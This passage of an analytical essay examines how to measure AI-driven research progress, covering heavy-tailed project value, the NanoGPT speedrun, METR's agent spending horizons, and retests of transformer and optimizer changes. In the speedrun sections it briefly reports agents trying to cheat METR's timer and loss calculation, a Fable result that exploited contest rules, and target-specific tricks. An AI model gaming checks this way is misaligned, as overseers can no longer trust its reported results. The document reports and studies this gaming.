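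The result changes if nobody can tell beforehand which projects will be valuable. Researchers then take on projects at random, and when an ordinary one finishes early they start another, which has a one in ten chance of being valuable. The average project takes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 of its old time, so the laboratory finishes about 182 projects a year, 18 of them valuable. Value and the number of finished projects both rise by 82%.

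A heavy tail doesn't by itself make throughput a bad measure. If every attempt is a draw from the same pool, more attempts bring proportionally more value in the long run, however unequal the payoffs are. Bing's projected 18% gain from 20% more ideas relies on this assumption, and Azevedo and colleagues have some evidence for it in the poor record of the screening. The assumption may not hold for research with AI. If agents make it easy to try a tenth variant of an old idea but not a first version of a new one, the extra attempts come from a worse pool, and the number of experiments will rise faster than their value.

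### How concentrated machine learning progress is

It is harder to tell whether machine learning research has a tail like Bing's, because nobody runs a standard test on every idea. The closest thing is a reconstruction of past progress in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Ho and colleagues had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to the same performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible.

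They began with ablations. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes turned out to be worth less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains from all the changes they tested suggested a total of 21.7, but the real combined gain was 7.9, because some improvements partly duplicate one another. (This is also a warning for anyone who adds up the gains from a team's separate projects.)

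That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that moving from LSTMs to the Transformer becomes more valuable as computing power grows. LSTMs are older networks that read a text one word at a time, and the Transformer is the design behind today's language models. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach one level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They then extrapolated to the computing budget that the trend among notable models gives for 2023, which is well below that of the very largest models. At that budget, they estimated that moving to an early Transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352.

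A mathematical analysis produced a second change of this kind, a new rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. An influential rule from 2020 had favored larger models. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases model size and training text equally, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate its benefit at a factor of 3.7. They estimate the combined benefit of all the other changes they included at a factor of 2.6.

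These factors multiply, so they are easiest to compare in doublings. The total factor of about 3,360 is 11.7 doublings, of which 8.5 came from the Transformer, 1.9 from the Chinchilla rule and 1.4 from everything else. The Transformer thus accounts for 72% of the progress, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88%.

The exact shares are uncertain. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating a trend far beyond that size. The two changes still account for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues vary the crucial slope by 25% in either direction. The earlier estimate is also 6.5 times their total, and the gap may include many small improvements, such as better data. Even if small improvements filled the whole gap, the two large changes would still account for about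 72% of the doublings.

Other limits matter more for the comparison with Bing. The study covers only changes that succeeded well enough for people to remember them, while Bing's data include the failures. It treats the Transformer as one change, although the Transformer's design combined several ideas. Its dozen or so cases are far too few to estimate a tail exponent. It also stops in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues have therefore shown that a few changes dominated one kind of progress in one period, but they haven't measured how the value of research projects varies in general.

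Their results also count against copying Bing's strategy of running many small tests. At Bing, a test on one million users measures the same thing as a test on 20 million, only with more noise. A proxy experiment on a small model may measure something different. The older rule for dividing a computing budget and the Chinchilla rule perform about equally well until models get large, so a laboratory could have compared them in a thousand small runs without learning which works better at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse in small models but better in large ones. A laboratory that relied on small tests would discard such algorithms, and it could not afford to test every idea at full scale.

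### Anthropic's case for incremental progress

*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives a different account of how the field advances. It responds to the objection that AI can't drive progress while people still choose the problems. The essay grants that a few "eureka" moments have mattered, such as the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. But it says such ideas come years apart. In between, it argues, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is now very good at this work. On this view, progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results, so software measures would capture most of what matters.

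The essay supports this with Anthropic's experience and doesn't measure how much progress came from each source. Its two examples are also very unequal by the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues, who put mixture-of-experts models at about a factor of 2. The claim that "most progress is incremental" is surely true if it means that most research work yields small gains. A heavy tail would produce that pattern, and nearly all of Bing's experiments were incremental too. But if the claim means that small gains add up to most of the improvement, the evidence for 2012 to 2023 contradicts it, at least for training efficiency.

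AI progress can look smooth even if it comes from a single idea, so Anthropic couldn't rely on that smoothness as evidence of many small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) does quote a survey by Grace of fields such as chess programs and physics simulation, which found that improvements "tend to be incremental" and form a fairly smooth curve over years. But Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same type of Transformer every year with more computing power and discovers nothing new. Its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all when measured against a Transformer without mixture-of-experts.

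The same example helps Anthropic's case in another way. The Transformer's advantage could grow into the hundreds only after someone scaled it up, which took years of finding and fixing what broke. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that computing power has driven most of the advance at the frontier, with modest contributions from shared and proprietary algorithms. (It covers only models without extended reasoning, and finds that better algorithms matter more for making smaller, cheaper models.) *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then have little effect until computing power caught up. If a breakthrough and the work of scaling it are each worth much less without the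 other, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

Anthropic's account may well be the more useful one for a company that wants to know how much AI will help over the next year. If paradigm shifts come years apart, most years won't contain one, and incremental work will supply nearly all the observable gains. But those years resemble the quarters without a top project in the earlier example. Speedups measured in them measure how much AI helps with incremental work, but provide no evidence on whether it brings the next Transformer any closer, which could matter more over a decade.

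Anthropic's essay also reports that the company's staff, working with AI, now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company has the capacity to pursue. Bing didn't have this problem, and Azevedo and colleagues could recommend testing everything because a rough test there needed only a small share of users. When a company has more ideas than it can test, someone has to choose among them, and the people at Microsoft who guessed the results of eight tests did slightly worse than chance. Researchers may be better judges of their own field, but that needs separate evidence. It would also help to have a research problem with a public record of many separate improvements and the gain from each, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

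## The NanoGPT speedrun, a research problem that resembles engineering

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters fastest on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a validation loss, a measure of its errors in predicting unseen text, of 3.28. Contestants may change the model's design, the training method and the code, and anyone who sets a record publishes their code. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

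### Why software measures suit the contest

Contestants don't know beforehand which change will work, so this is research. But the value of a working change is clear: it is the number of seconds saved. Contestants can also check a change quickly, because a training run takes less than two minutes. Times vary with the hardware, so a contestant first reruns the current record on their own machines, and the maintainer credits them only with the difference between that time and the new version's. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's rerun took 86.74 and the new version 86.22. The maintainer therefore took 0.52 seconds off the official record, which became 85.58.

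When changes can be tested quickly, failed attempts waste little time or compute. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve a similar small training program for about two days. The agent tried about 700 changes, using training runs of about five minutes, and found about 20 that worked, which together improved the training time by about 11%. This 3% success rate is far below Bing's, but each failure took only a few minutes on one chip.

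Progress is also regular. METR reports that contestants cut the training time by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026 through many small changes, none worth more than 8%. Deep ideas didn't dominate the earlier period either. METR graded each record by how hard its idea was to find, and the changes it graded shallow or moderate account for a 21-fold speedup out of the total of 31, or almost nine tenths of the doublings. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues credited the Transformer alone with 72% of the doublings in their reconstruction. Counting records is therefore a reasonable way to measure progress in the contest, much as counting merged changes is for a website.

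The contest doesn't measure how valuable a change is outside it. In October 2024 a contestant introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training), which cut the training time by 21%. A later contestant cut it by 30%, mostly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool. By the contest's measure, the switch was the larger improvement. But developers of much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, have since adopted Muon, so it was probably far more valuable. We therefore can't tell from training times whether the value of the records outside the contest has a heavy tail.

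### The price of a 1% improvement

Regular progress allowed METR to estimate how much human labor an improvement takes. It interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and improved the training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. The records varied widely. One took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%.

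METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and the discussion around it. The estimates came to 10 hours per 1%. The model had underestimated the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which brings the figure to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The effort needed for each 1% improvement stayed surprisingly stable as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. In a standard economic model of research, efficiency *A* grows at a rate of R × A^(−β), where *R* is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The effort needed for each 1% then rises in proportion to A^β. Efficiency doubled while this effort hardly changed, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

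These figures probably understate the human effort. METR left out about 500 hours that one contestant reported spending over the year on thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, which is more than the 24 hours that the records in the interviews took on average. METR also left out the work of outside researchers whose papers contestants borrowed from. It roughly estimates that an invented change takes about eight times as many hours per 1% as one imported from elsewhere.

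The contestants spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. For one record, a contestant spent about 20 hours looking for a promising idea and only a few hours tuning it. Another record came from a three-day search through about 30 ideas, most of which didn't work. Each of the two contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power for all their records, and one said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute." So labor is the scarce input, as software measures assume, but an agent that only wrote code faster would save these contestants little labor.

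### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR used the human cost to define an agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. If a(x) is the percentage improvement from spending *x* dollars on an agent, the horizon is the value of *x* at which

a(x) = x / 2,500.

The agent achieves more than a person for the same money below this budget, and less above it. The budget includes the costs of running both the model and the experiments. Counting experiments matters in research because an agent can save labor by wasting computing power.

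METR ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had continuous access to 32 H100 chips. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had a horizon of $0, and the other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 made the largest final improvement, about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 improved by about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress during their runs because progress was tracked by each agent's best time so far. Training times vary by chance, so the best of many measurements keeps improving even if the program doesn't. If an agent tests 100 equally fast variants once each, the best time will typically beat the average by 2.5 standard deviations. METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, and the gains from these two models vanished.

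The remaining gains were real, but not all of them were useful. METR asked the contest's maintainer to review the changes from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and he estimated that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to merge. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and about 50% of GPT-5.5's. Most of the rejected speedup came from tricks that depended on the exact target loss. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading, which the model found by timing the steps of its own training runs. But he described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help little with other models.

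Counting only the mergeable share, Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 0.9% and GPT-5.5 by about 0.5%. At METR's price, people would have achieved these improvements for about $2,250 and $1,250, respectively. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doesn't expect a cheaper setup to raise the largest speedup much.

The horizon also depends heavily on the human price, which is uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, now below GPT-5.5's $160. If it costs $10,000, the horizons rise to $14,400 for Opus 4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5. So the horizon is more useful for comparing models that are far apart than as an absolute value.

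### Why early gains fade

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, it might seem that a company should run it ten times and get ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain why this fails by comparing research to picking apples with a robot that can reach only the lower branches. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, *x_H* and *x_A* the money spent on people and agents, and *r_H* and *r_A* the rates at which they find apples. Then

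apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H).

Both people and agents pick the low apples, but only people pick the high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as a person does, with *r_A* = 1 and *r_H* = 0.1 per thousand dollars. With the first $1,000, the agent picks 19% of all the apples and a person would pick 10%. At about $3,400, both have picked 29%, so this is the agent's expenditure horizon. Spending another $3,400 on the agent adds only 1%, because it has nearly run out of apples it can reach. Spending it on a person instead adds 20%.

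A sensible company would switch to people well before the horizon. In this example, the agent has picked 22% of the apples after $1,350, and the next dollar would pick as many apples whether spent on the agent or a person. A person would have needed about $2,500 to pick that 22%, so the agent has saved the company about $1,200, roughly a third of the agent's horizon.

If AI makes researchers faster, the progress multiplier lasts for as long as they use it. In the apple-picking model, a new agent instead produces a single jump in progress, and people then continue at their old rate until a better agent arrives. A company that extrapolated from its progress during the jump would greatly overestimate its future progress. But if better agents arrive every few months, the jumps could look like steady acceleration.

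METR's results fit this model only roughly. The weakest AI systems stopped improving almost at once, as the model predicts, but the strongest kept gaining about the same amount each time their spending doubled, so their progress slowed steeply without reaching a clear ceiling. Neither the model nor METR's runs included people working with agents.

### Newer agents on a related contest

Results from another version of the speedrun suggest that agents have improved quickly. In this version, contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and compete to reach the target in the fewest training steps. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes letting two agents do about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. But the agents built on records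 that people had published, and they couldn't improve the baseline when Prime Intellect required their ideas to be new.

In August Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, when the human record stood at 2,600. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the record. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These percentages look far better than METR's partly because Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record, whereas METR's started from it. Chance also affects the results, since two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

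Throughput misses much of what makes a good researcher, even in a contest as close to engineering as the speedrun. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found similar ideas. The ranking hardly changed when Prime Intellect compared the models at an equal number of experiments, so the number of experiments doesn't explain it either. The better agents repeated tests that had borderline results and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. The weaker ones dropped ideas after a single run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea.

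### A 52-fold speedup

Anthropic has a similar test with much higher scores. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

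Anthropic's 52-fold speedup and the 1.5% speedup in METR's runs are compatible because the starting points differ. Contestants had been improving the speedrun code for almost two years before METR's agents worked on it, while Anthropic's code still had a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns that its score depends heavily on that room for improvement and isn't a real-world training speedup. Agents' gains on code that companies already use tend to be smaller than Anthropic's. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's AlphaEvolve, which sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23% and recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power through better scheduling.

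The score also measures how much faster the *program* runs, so it isn't a task speedup, a researcher uplift or a progress multiplier. Calculating a task speedup would require knowing how long Mythos Preview takes to make the program four times faster, which takes a person four to eight hours.

Even comparisons between models on this test have needed correction. Anthropic discovered that the processor had varied between runs, which changed the measured times. According to the Mythos 5 system card, Mythos Preview scored 61 on a fixed processor, compared with 42 in its own system card. In the same rerun, Opus 4.8 scored 33, well below the 51 of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvements, although its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. After these corrections, scores still rise overall, from about 4 for Opus 4 to about 70 for Mythos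 5.

Such scores are good evidence that AI has become much better at speeding up code with a clear target, but they imply little about research as a whole. In the system card that reports the score of 70, Anthropic judges that AI is still "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress, and that the acceleration is mostly in engineering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that METR found a similar split when it tested a later model. That model did markedly better than Fable 5 on a low-budget version of the speedrun, but remained below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgment.

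### Conditions under which the analogy holds

METR's criteria for choosing a problem can also serve as conditions for treating research like engineering. Five of them concern the problem itself.

| Condition | How far the speedrun meets it | Research that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed number defines success | Fully: the time needed to reach a loss of 3.28 | Explaining how a model arrives at its answers, where no single score decides between explanations |
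| Progress comes in regular steps | Well since January 2025, with no gain above 8% | The search for a successor to the Transformer |
| Checking a result is cheap | Mostly: runs are short, but noise means repeating them | Training methods whose benefit appears only in a frontier model, after millions of dollars of computing |
| People know what human effort achieves | Roughly, from interviews and public records | A new problem that few people have worked on |
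| The test resembles the work that matters | Partly: Muon proved useful in large models, but many settings may not | Fine-tuning the settings of one small model to reach one exact target |

Results are also only easy to check if the agent can't cheat. In early versions of METR's task, agents tried to cheat, and METR had to take the timer and the loss calculation out of their control. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable set the best result in a similar image recognition contest, but that people had to regrade it because part of the speedup came from exploiting the rules. Software teams have the same problem when an agent passes the tests without fixing the bug.

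The other three criteria concern the agent's history with the problem. Earlier agents should not have already found the easy improvements. A company's own training code fails this condition after agents have tuned it for months, and record 78 also included some work by agents. The agent also shouldn't know the answers, so the task can't be to retrace published discoveries. When METR started Opus 4.7 from the much older record 12, the agent wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements." Finally, the developer shouldn't have trained the agent on the problem. Research on popular public benchmarks often fails this condition, and the speedrun may fail it too, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains on the speedrun.

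Some work at AI companies comes close to meeting the conditions. METR expects some improvements to post-training and inference efficiency to be cheap to check. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at finding better prompts and tools for an existing model, and less well at pretraining, where feedback is slow and expensive.

A single project can also meet the conditions at one stage and fail them at another. While the researcher with the sparse attention idea compares small models, she has a clear measure of error and can repeat a doubtful test with little compute. When her company decides whether to use the idea in its next large model, the decisive test takes much more compute, and a gain seen in the small models may disappear at the larger scale.

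## Retests of transformer changes and optimizers, and the value of negative results

Several groups have retested published improvements under equal conditions, in shared code and in larger models, and most of the gains likewise shrank or vanished. These retests resemble Microsoft's record of its experiments at Bing, except that nearly every retested idea had already worked at least once in its inventors' own tests.

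### Changes to the Transformer

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but few had come into wide use. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt many of them in a single Google codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their baseline was a fairly standard Transformer with 223 million parameters. For each change they trained a new model on the same data, nearly always with the same optimizer and settings, and tried to keep either the parameter count or the computation about equal. They compared the models' errors in pretraining, their scores on three language tasks after fine-tuning, and their translations from English to German. They also ran the first eighth of pretraining five times for each model to see how much the results varied by chance.

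Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, and only eight beat it by more than 0.02. Five of those eight are versions of the gated activation function, in which one signal inside the network scales another. The other three have about two to five times as many parameters as the baseline but use only some of them at each step.

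Narang and colleagues considered several explanations for this. They thought their code and tasks were unlikely to be at fault, since one of the Transformer's inventors had written the code and the tasks covered most of the Transformer's common uses. They asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the new implementations, and all six who replied said these were correct. Poor tuning was harder to rule out. They tried 25 more configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, and only two beat the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the baseline's 2.182 after the same amount of training. They concluded that changes to the Transformer often don't transfer to other code and tasks.

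But changes first developed in this same codebase did unusually well, and the people who ran the retest had invented some of them. Either these were better ideas, or an idea's success depends partly on details of the code that no paper mentions. If it depends on those details, some of the failures were also due to the code and not the idea.

At least two of the small changes that helped in 2021, a gated activation function called SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalization, are now standard. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) included both in the baseline it used to test 19 newer changes at Tencent. The models had 1.2 billion parameters and were judged mainly by their average score on 12 benchmarks. Three training runs of the baseline from different random starts had scores with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.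 Relative to that noise, six changes helped, six hurt and seven made no clear difference, which is close to the split among Microsoft's ideas.

Even the six successes were doubtful. If none of 19 changes has any effect, the chance that at least one passes a test at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two of the six remained significant. One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

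The results at 3 billion parameters are otherwise more encouraging than the paper's title. All seven promising changes that completed training at that size beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Results from the smaller models therefore predicted well whether a change would help, but poorly which change would help most. The best change at 3 billion parameters had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion, with a gain too small to distinguish from noise. However, all seven comparisons use the same single run of the larger baseline, so an unlucky baseline run would have made every change look better than it was.

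### Optimizer speedups that shrink

Inventors of new optimizers usually report a single number, the speedup over AdamW, which has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Many have claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten rivals against a carefully tuned AdamW. They defined the speedup as

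speedup = training text AdamW needs to reach a given loss / training text the new optimizer needs.

None of the rivals exceeded about 1.4.

Weak baselines explain much of the difference. An optimizer's most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. Several earlier papers used AdamW with a learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the new optimizers' claimed speedups. Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair, because even similar optimizers can need very different ones. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped.

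The speedups also shrank as models grew. Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, was about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where the models it trained did no better on benchmarks than AdamW's. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but this prediction may be wrong, since the far larger Kimi K2 was trained with a Muon variant. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, when the learning rate falls. A laboratory that stops its tests early to save compute may therefore pick the worse optimizer.

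Which optimizer wins also depends on what the experimenter holds equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which covers small language and image models, Muon won all 20 comparisons with equal data. With equal training time, AdamW won for language because Muon's own calculations took up more than half the time. AdamW's performance also dropped less when settings were chosen at random. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the ranking after fine-tuning can change with the amount of pretraining data.

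The disappointing result at 1.2 billion parameters led to a better method. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) began by asking whether Muon could keep its advantage in larger models. Standard training shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step, which indirectly controls how fast they change direction. Their new method, Hyperball, instead fixes the size of the weights and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a speedup of 20% to 30% over AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon.

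In the optimizer version of the speedrun, however, Muon reached the target in 3,325 steps both with and without Hyperball, although its final loss was very slightly lower with Hyperball. A researcher who looked only at those step counts would have had little reason to pursue Hyperball.

### What a failed pilot is worth

Laboratories would like to find out that an idea fails before they pay for a full-scale run, so they try it in a cheap pilot first. Take a team whose full runs cost 1,000 units of compute each and succeed one time in ten. A pilot costs 50 units, passes every working idea and stops 80% of the failing ones. The expected spending per idea is then

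50 + (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) × 1,000 = 330,

instead of 1,000. Yet 72% of the pilots (0.9 × 0.8) yield nothing to merge. Each of these negative results costs 50 units and saves 1,000.

With a budget of 100,000 units, the team's year looks like this:

| | Without pilots | With pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tried | 100 | 303 |
| Full runs | 100 | 85 |
| All experiments | 100 | 388 |
| Working ideas found | 10 | 30 |
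| Share of experiments that yield nothing to merge | 90% | 92% |

The team finds three times as many working ideas for the same money, but its score on a throughput measure depends on what the measure counts. The number of full runs falls by 15%, while the number of experiments nearly quadruples. The number of merged changes triples, which correctly reflects the improvement here because the example treats all working ideas as equally valuable. But if the team has only 100 ideas a year, it merges ten changes with or without pilots, and a count of merged changes doesn't reflect the drop in spending from 100,000 units to 33,000.

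A failure rate over all experiments makes the team look slightly worse, and a manager could lower it by abolishing the pilots or allowing only safe ideas. The software measure works better when applied more literally. DORA counts releases that need immediate repair and ignores faults that engineers catch in testing. If the full run counts as the release, the failure rate falls from 90% to 64%.

Real pilots also screen out some ideas that would have worked. If this one screened out half of them, finding a working idea would take 5,600 units instead of 3,300, still well below the 10,000 it takes without pilots. This assumes that the team has plenty of other ideas and that the lost ones were no better than average. The second assumption may be wrong, since Gundlach and colleagues warn that the most important improvements can look modest in small models. Losing the Transformer, for example, would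 have outweighed any savings on other ideas.

### Testing the riskiest part first

The order of the work within a project matters too. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, considers projects in which every part must succeed. People are tempted to begin with the easy parts, and then waste that work when a hard part turns out to be impossible. He recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per hour. If a part takes *T* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment, failures arrive at a rate of

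λ = ln(1/p) / T.

The researcher should do the part with the highest λ first.

One part of the sparse attention project might be writing code that runs the new method quickly on the company's chips, which takes 40 hours and succeeds 90% of the time. Another might be testing whether the method works at all, using slow, simple code, which takes 10 hours and succeeds 30% of the time. The failure rates are about 0.003 and 0.12 per hour, so the test should come first. The researcher then expects to spend 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 hours, compared with 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 49 hours in the other order.

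Software measures reward writing the fast code before running the test, even though that order is slower. A researcher who works this way will usually have something to merge after a week, whether or not anyone ever needs it. Running the test first leaves the researcher with nothing to merge seven times in ten.

Measurements of AI's effect have a similar bias. If a coding agent could write the fast code in one hour instead of 40, the work would take about 10 hours whether the researcher tested first or wrote the code first. The researcher who tests first would become about twice as fast, and the one who writes the code first about five times as fast. The second speedup would be larger because the agent would mostly save work that testing first would have avoided.

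The probabilities in such calculations are guesses, as Steinhardt says of his own examples. But he suggests ways to learn more before doing the full work, such as building a slow version of a method, or a version that cheats on one difficult component to show how well the whole system could perform at best.

### More proxy experiments or better ones

Agents make it easy to run many more proxy experiments, and drug companies have already been through a similar change. Through the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year, and screening each compound later became about ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) suggest that the tests had become worse at predicting which drugs would work in people, and that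 this outweighed the gains in speed.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate drug has a score on a cheap test and a true value that only a later, expensive test reveals. Both follow bell curves, and their correlation, ρ, is the cheap test's *predictive validity*. The company develops the candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. Testing more candidates lets it raise the threshold, since it can reject more of them. Scannell and Bosley find that when good candidates are rare, raising ρ by 0.1 often improves the success rate of the chosen candidates more than testing ten times as many candidates.

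A simplified version shows why. If a laboratory tests *n* ideas and picks the one with the highest score, the expected true value of its choice is

ρ × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. This maximum grows very slowly, from 2.51 for 100 draws to 3.24 for 1,000.

| Correlation between proxy and full scale | Value of the best-scoring idea out of 100 | Value of the best-scoring idea out of 1,000 |
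|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

(Values are in standard deviations above the average idea.)

Running more proxy experiments helps most when the proxy is already good. With 100 tests and a correlation of 0.3, raising the correlation to 0.4 helps slightly more than running ten times as many tests. If the laboratory gets its 1,000 tests by using smaller models, and this lowers the correlation to 0.2, it ends up with a worse idea than it did with 100 tests. But when the correlation is already 0.8, running ten times as many tests adds 0.58, more than twice what another 0.1 of correlation would add.

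Repeating a test removes noise, which was the only problem with Bing's small tests, but it doesn't raise predictive validity, because Scannell and Bosley define that for very large samples. A thousand repeats of a test on a tiny model will not correct for a difference between tiny models and large ones. Adding a second test may not help either, and in the drug model it can make the choices worse if its results correlate closely with the first test's but poorly with the final outcome. Two tests on models of nearly the same small size could easily have this problem.

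In machine learning, how good a proxy is seems to depend on the kind of change being tested. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) finds that the choice of training data generally affects small and large models in similar ways, even when their compute differs by a factor of 175, though much smaller proxies sometimes fail. The 20 changes that Andrej Karpathy's agent found in a small model also carried over to a larger one, where they produced the 11% speedup, according to Fortune (2026). Muon's shrinking advantage is an example of a change that carried over less well. The choice of metric also matters. Sigmoid Attention, one of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested, raised the model's loss by only 2.4% but cut its benchmark score by 16 points.

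Laboratories have some advantages over drug companies. They can sometimes improve a proxy at almost no cost. *DataDecide* (2025) finds that in small models, the probability a model gives to the correct answer predicts the best training data at least as well as the share of questions it gets right. Laboratories can also combine many modest improvements in one model. And they can check their proxies fairly quickly with larger runs, which are expensive but necessary. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small experiments alone can't establish whether their results hold at a larger scale.

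The exact trade-off in the drug model therefore shouldn't be applied to AI, because nobody has measured ρ for most kinds of AI research and payoffs may have a heavier tail than a bell curve. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and usually got similar results. Their explanation for why drug tests became less predictive may apply better to AI. They suggest that the most predictive tests lead to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases with worse tests. AI laboratories may similarly use up the improvements that show in small models first, and be left with those that don't.

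### Failures that teach nothing

All of this assumes that people run the pilots properly. Suppose half of the pilots in the earlier example contain a bug that makes any idea look bad. The share that yields nothing then rises from 72% to 86%, and a rejected idea has a 6% chance of working instead of zero, not much below the 10% it had before the pilot. The laboratory's records would look much the same in both cases, with a long list of ideas that "didn't work."

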